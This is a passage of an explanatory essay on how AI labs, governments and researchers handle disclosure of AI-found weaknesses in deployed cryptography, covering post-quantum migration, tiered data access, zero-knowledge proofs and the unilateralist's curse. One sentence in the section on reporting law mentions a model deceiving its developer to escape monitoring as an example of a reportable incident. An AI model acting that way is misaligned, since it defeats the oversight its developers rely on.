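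Two weeks was enough to settle that question because the attack is so far from practical. A closer call would probably have taken much longer, since checking the attack on seven rounds of AES took a month. But each extra week of review gives the news more time to leak and other laboratories more time to find the same result. A review also can't prevent every misunderstanding. Matishak and Martin describe a backlash from security specialists, who pointed out that quantum computers were still years away from use outside research laboratories.

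### The weaknesses of December 2026

On December 2, two days after the lattice papers came out, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, issued a joint statement with two other agencies on a different matter. They said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the faster move. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

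The agencies did not name the companies or the algorithms, and Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the warning was about the lattice papers. On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice research, and that it concerned other algorithms in current use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels and would not say who had made it. The Financial Times linked the discovery to Anthropic and OpenAI that day, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

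Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the report in a joint statement on December 5. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed because they are in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

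OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to their cryptography findings and have not named the affected algorithms. They are also not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, adds that neither the companies nor the government have said whether the discoveries weaken the mathematical assumptions behind those algorithms or break them completely.

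### What a vague warning can achieve

Johnson calls the disclosure "messy and confusing" and reports that people filled the gaps in it with increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The official messages made this worse. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" in its notice, while the joint statement played down the immediate danger. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true if the danger is serious but not immediate, and the agencies could have prevented much of the worry by saying so in a single statement.

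The warning was still useful because people could act on it without knowing the details. Whatever the weaknesses are, the advice is to move to the post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies* that nothing public showed why the warnings had been issued, but that the advice would make sense under any explanation he could think of.

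A warning about a system with no replacement would be much less helpful, because users would have nothing safer to switch to and attackers would learn that there was a weakness to find. Bostrom calls this risk an idea hazard, and keeping a warning vague never removes it entirely. Anyone who reads the companies' statement now knows that an AI model can find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

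### Moving to new cryptography

Holding back details only helps if people use the time to protect themselves. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA told organisations to list the public-key algorithms they use, update the systems that manage their keys and identify equipment they cannot update. From January 1, 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

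| Who | Target for moving to post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 |
| Google | 2029 |
| Highest-priority UK systems | End of 2030 |
| Most important US government systems | 2030 for keys, 2031 for signatures |
| All US agencies | 2035 |

The American dates come from Matishak and Martin's account of an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, but Otto reports that the order moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. Google's date comes from Sabin's *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years out and have since shortened their schedules, while the British government has kept its timetable, though Whitehouse said the British deadlines "aren't optional".

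Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and automatic updates will get the remaining protection without doing anything. Equipment is harder to protect because, as Sabin points out, some machines keep the same built-in protections for as long as they operate, so an organisation that buys the wrong one may have to replace it.

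Cryptographic agility would make the next migration easier, because an organisation could change the algorithm without replacing the machine. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* treats it as part of the current migration, since cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. But attackers can sometimes trick software that accepts several algorithms into using the weakest, so an organisation also has to switch off the old algorithm once the new one works.

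Even a fast migration can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Suppose data has to stay secret for x years, the migration takes y years, and a practical attack arrives in z years. Some data will be exposed if

x + y > z

For example, if medical records must stay secret for ten years and a hospital needs four years to migrate, a record sent just before the migration ends must stay secret until year 14. An attack that arrives in year 10 would expose that record four years too early.

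Deciding when to publish a withheld attack on encryption is hard because, even after everyone has stopped using the cipher, anyone who recorded old messages may still be able to use the attack to read them. With an ordinary software flaw, the finder can usually publish once most people have installed the repair. The timing is also easier for attacks on digital signatures, since a forger gains little from a signature that nobody accepts any more.

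### Giving the data to vetted users

In biology, the dangerous part of a finding is often a large dataset, which researchers can separate from the general lesson. A team led by Microsoft separated the two in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025. The team used AI to redesign proteins of concern on a computer and found that the software that screens DNA orders failed to recognise many of the redesigned versions. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

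The researchers first told the makers of the screening software, who improved their programs. On average, the updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to keep their function. The team published the problem and its general method only after these updates. It left the sensitive data and some of the code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva, which sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, with stricter conditions for more hazardous material. Researchers who want access have to say who they are, where they work and what the data is for.

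Requiring researchers to apply for access to the data lets other scientists check the work without putting the designs on a public website. But someone has to read the applications for as long as the data is dangerous, and a researcher without a well-known employer may find it hard to qualify. Once a vetted user has a copy, only trust and a contract stop them from passing it on.

Tiered access would be much less useful for a mathematical attack. The *Science* paper could explain the problem without the designs, but the dangerous part of a short proof may be inseparable from the rest. A colleague who reads the proof once can remember the main idea, even if access is later revoked.

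### Proving a result without showing it

Google tried a different approach in March 2026, when it published a new estimate of what a quantum computer would need to break the elliptic curve cryptography that protects many cryptocurrencies. Its researchers had designed a more efficient quantum circuit, the list of operations the computer carries out. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, its basic units, could find a private key in minutes. Earlier estimates of the number of qubits were about 20 times higher. No such machine exists, but the result gives people less time to prepare.

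Other scientists would normally ask to see the circuit before believing the estimate. Google kept the circuit secret and published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing why. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such proofs in the 1980s.

Google's version worked roughly as follows:

1. Google published a digital fingerprint of the secret circuit. Any change to the circuit would change the fingerprint, so Google could not swap it for another one later.
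2. It wrote a public program that counts the circuit's operations and tests whether the circuit gives the right answers. The program derives the test questions from the fingerprint, so Google could not pick easy ones.
3. It ran the program on the secret circuit, using software that also produces a short mathematical proof that the program ran correctly.
4. Anyone can check this short proof, which shows that a circuit of the stated size passed the tests.

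Passing the tests is very strong evidence that the circuit works. If it gave the wrong answer to 1% of questions, it would have about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 of them (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). An ordinary computer can run the tests because they cover only the circuit's arithmetic, not the whole quantum attack. The proof therefore supports the count of operations. The number of physical qubits and the running time also depend on assumptions about future hardware, which readers have to judge.

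The public program can also contain mistakes. The security company Trail of Bits soon exploited bugs in it to make a convincing proof of an even better circuit, which did not exist. Google fixed the bugs, and its estimate was unaffected. Readers of a zero-knowledge proof still have to trust that the program tests what it is supposed to test.

In principle, Anthropic and OpenAI could have done the same by proving that Lean had accepted a secret proof. But a zero-knowledge proof hides only the reasons for a statement. It has to reveal the statement itself, which would presumably name the algorithm or the mathematical problem, and the companies kept that secret too. The method suits a finder who is willing to announce what is possible but not how to do it.

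### How long a secret lasts

In 1974, IBM researchers designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES) knew about *differential cryptanalysis*, a general method of attack that compares how small differences between messages affect the encrypted results. They designed DES to resist it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. It stayed secret for about 16 years, until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered it independently and published it around 1990. In 1994, Don Coppersmith of IBM explained that publishing the design would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers and weakened the United States' advantage over other countries.

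The secrecy did not harm DES's users, because IBM had already protected them. But designers of other ciphers were not warned, and Biham and Shamir showed that their method worked against FEAL, a Japanese cipher from the 1980s. Secrecy like this also makes people suspicious. IBM would not explain some of its design choices, and people wondered for years whether the NSA had put a hidden weakness in DES.

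The British government's lead in public-key cryptography was shorter. Its mathematician Clifford Cocks worked out a version of RSA in 1973, four years before Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. In 2026, the gap between rival laboratories was sometimes too short to measure from outside. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day, and then found serious weaknesses in deployed cryptography within months of each other. It is unclear from their statement whether the weaknesses were exactly the same.

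A simple model shows why the gap matters. Suppose a rediscovery is equally likely at any moment and takes m years on average. The chance that nobody has repeated the finding after t years is

e^(−t/m)

If defenders need three years to replace a cipher, a finding has an 83% chance of staying secret that long when m is 16 years, but only about a 0.25% chance when m is six months.

The real averages are unknown, and a few famous cases are a poor guide to them. Sixteen years is how long it took for somebody to *publish* differential cryptanalysis. Another country's intelligence service might have found it much earlier and kept quiet, and then secrecy protected less than it seemed to. But the next finder may be just as careful as the first. OpenAI and Anthropic both went to the US government, so a second discovery did not lead to an attack.

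The two rival companies have similar models and budgets and tend to test the same things, so they are likely to find the same results at the same time. A criminal gang with a weaker model might take years longer. But weaker models improve, and as the companies said in their statement, "American labs are not the only research labs". It is therefore sensible to treat secrecy as a delay of uncertain length and to start repairs at once.

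### The unilateralist's curse

When several people hold the same finding, any one of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) describe the consequences in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If n holders decide independently and each has a probability p of publishing, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten people know of a finding and each is independently 10% likely to publish it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Publication is therefore likely even if nine in ten of them think it is a mistake.

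This can happen even if all ten want to do what is best, because they can make honest errors in estimating the effects of publication. Some will be too optimistic and others too pessimistic, and the one who publishes will be the most optimistic. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of ten estimates is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the truth. The most optimistic person can therefore easily believe that publishing a finding is beneficial when it is somewhat harmful.

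Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each holder give weight to what the others think, for example by taking a vote. In the illustration, requiring a second holder to agree cuts the chance of publication from 65% to 26%, and requiring six of the ten to agree cuts it to about one in 6,800. But a group can also be too cautious. If publication is a good idea and each of the ten is 90% likely to see this, requiring unanimity would allow it only 35% of the time.

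Anthropic and OpenAI partly acted as a group by consulting the same government and issuing one statement. They also restricted access to the findings, which reduces the number of people who could reveal them. If there were only two holders, each with an independent 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one would publish would be 19%. That figure will rise if more laboratories find the same thing, and those laboratories may not know who else has it or whom to consult.

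The formula assumes that the holders decide independently, which is rarely completely true. Ten researchers who read the same arguments will tend to reach the same decision, and if they always agreed, the chance would stay at 10% regardless of their number. The curse is therefore worst when the holders are strangers with different values, as independent discoverers in different countries often are.

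### An earlier attempt at voluntary review

The United States has tried to coordinate such decisions before. In the late 1970s, academics began to publish serious work on cryptography, and the NSA worried that this work would help foreign governments protect their messages or read American ones. In 1981, a study group set up by the American Council on Education proposed a compromise. Authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask them to change a paper or hold it back, but they could refuse.

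One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. He had reason to be wary, because the government had briefly put a secrecy order on one of his patent applications in 1978. Some researchers sent in their papers, but no one was required to, and cryptography became an open academic subject.

The arrangement in 2026 looks rather similar. Two private parties took their results to the government before publication and accepted its advice, at least in part. The main difference is who has the results. In 1981, they were spread among professors who built their careers on publishing. A company that sells AI models loses much less by keeping a theorem to itself, and it deals with the same government on many other matters. It is therefore more likely to cooperate, which helps keep results secret but gives outsiders less reason to assume someone will object if the secrecy goes on too long.

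### Secrecy, open research and who benefits

Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, supports holding back attacks on systems in use while people assess and repair them. But *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing discovery. She argues that cryptography is strong because people have spent decades attacking it in the open. She adds that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a handful of companies, and that if American laboratories stopped looking, their adversaries would continue.

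Anthropic and OpenAI cite this argument in their statement, which Johnson reads as a reply to people who want to restrict such research. Goldwasser and the AI companies all have an interest here. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as *Fortune* disclosed beside her article, and the AI companies want to keep testing their models. The argument is still a good one for looking for dangerous findings. It gives much less support to keeping them secret for long, since Goldwasser says open scrutiny is what makes cryptography trustworthy.

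CIRG's request that the companies share their failed attacks would restore some of that scrutiny. A failure can be quite informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a cipher has a serious weakness, and a model would find such a weakness 80% of the time. If the model finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how often a model would find a weakness that exists. Without a record of attempts, outsiders can't even tell whether a model attacked a cipher and failed or never tried.

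Publishing failures can reveal a success that a company wants to withhold. If a company listed every widely used cipher that its models had failed to break, readers would suspect that they had broken any that were missing. The company could leave out several others at random, or wait until the affected users had switched, but either would make the list less useful. CIRG's request is easiest to meet for systems that people are still considering, because a company has no reason to hide a success against those.

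The case for secrecy is strongest when a fix exists, people are installing it, and few others are close to the same discovery. The case weakens as the months pass. The companies have given no date for publishing their methods, and users of the affected systems can't judge whether the delay benefits them.

The Rupture Brief raises the concern that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming "the private holding" of two companies and the officials they consult. Those officials include the NSA, which protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, and a weakness that others don't know about could help it spy. Whitehouse said that he expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security" and beyond the reach of criminals, which is more reassuring for bank customers than for foreign diplomats. The main adviser on when to publish could therefore benefit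 from a delay, though this isn't evidence that the agency has used the weaknesses.

Secret findings can also be stolen. In 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that, according to former officials, came from the NSA. One of the tools exploited a flaw in Windows that the agency had reportedly known about for years. Microsoft had released a fix a month before the leak, but many people had not installed it, and the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. A written proof would be even easier to carry out of a building than a set of hacking tools.

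### Whether anyone has to report a finding

No American law appears to require a company to tell the government about a mathematical weakness that its AI has found. Anthropic and OpenAI mention no legal duty in their statement, and the agencies describe their dealings with AI companies as a partnership.

Existing laws cover related cases. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Finding a correct proof when asked is neither. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting. A public algorithm has no manufacturer to report its weaknesses, and nobody has publicly reported an attack that uses the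 weaknesses discussed here.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret. In 1987, it issued such an order for an identification method based on zero-knowledge proofs, which the Israeli inventors had already presented in public, but soon withdrew the order. The law does little to keep an AI company's theorem secret, since the company can choose not to apply for a patent.

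Before any of these discoveries were made, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) proposed a more suitable system in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*. Congress would require developers of advanced models to report dual-use capabilities to an office in the Department of Commerce. The office would sort the reports and pass them to the agencies and companies best able to respond. At the time, an executive order from President Biden required companies to report some safety tests. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that a new administration might overturn the order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

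They estimated that the office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That might be enough for reports on what a model can do in general, but specific findings take much more work. If each took two people a month to check, as the AES attack did, 15 full-time experts could check about 90 a year. A reporting law would therefore need a way of deciding which findings to check first, and money for people who can do it. It would also create one place that holds every unrepaired weakness, which thieves and foreign intelligence services would be very keen to break into.
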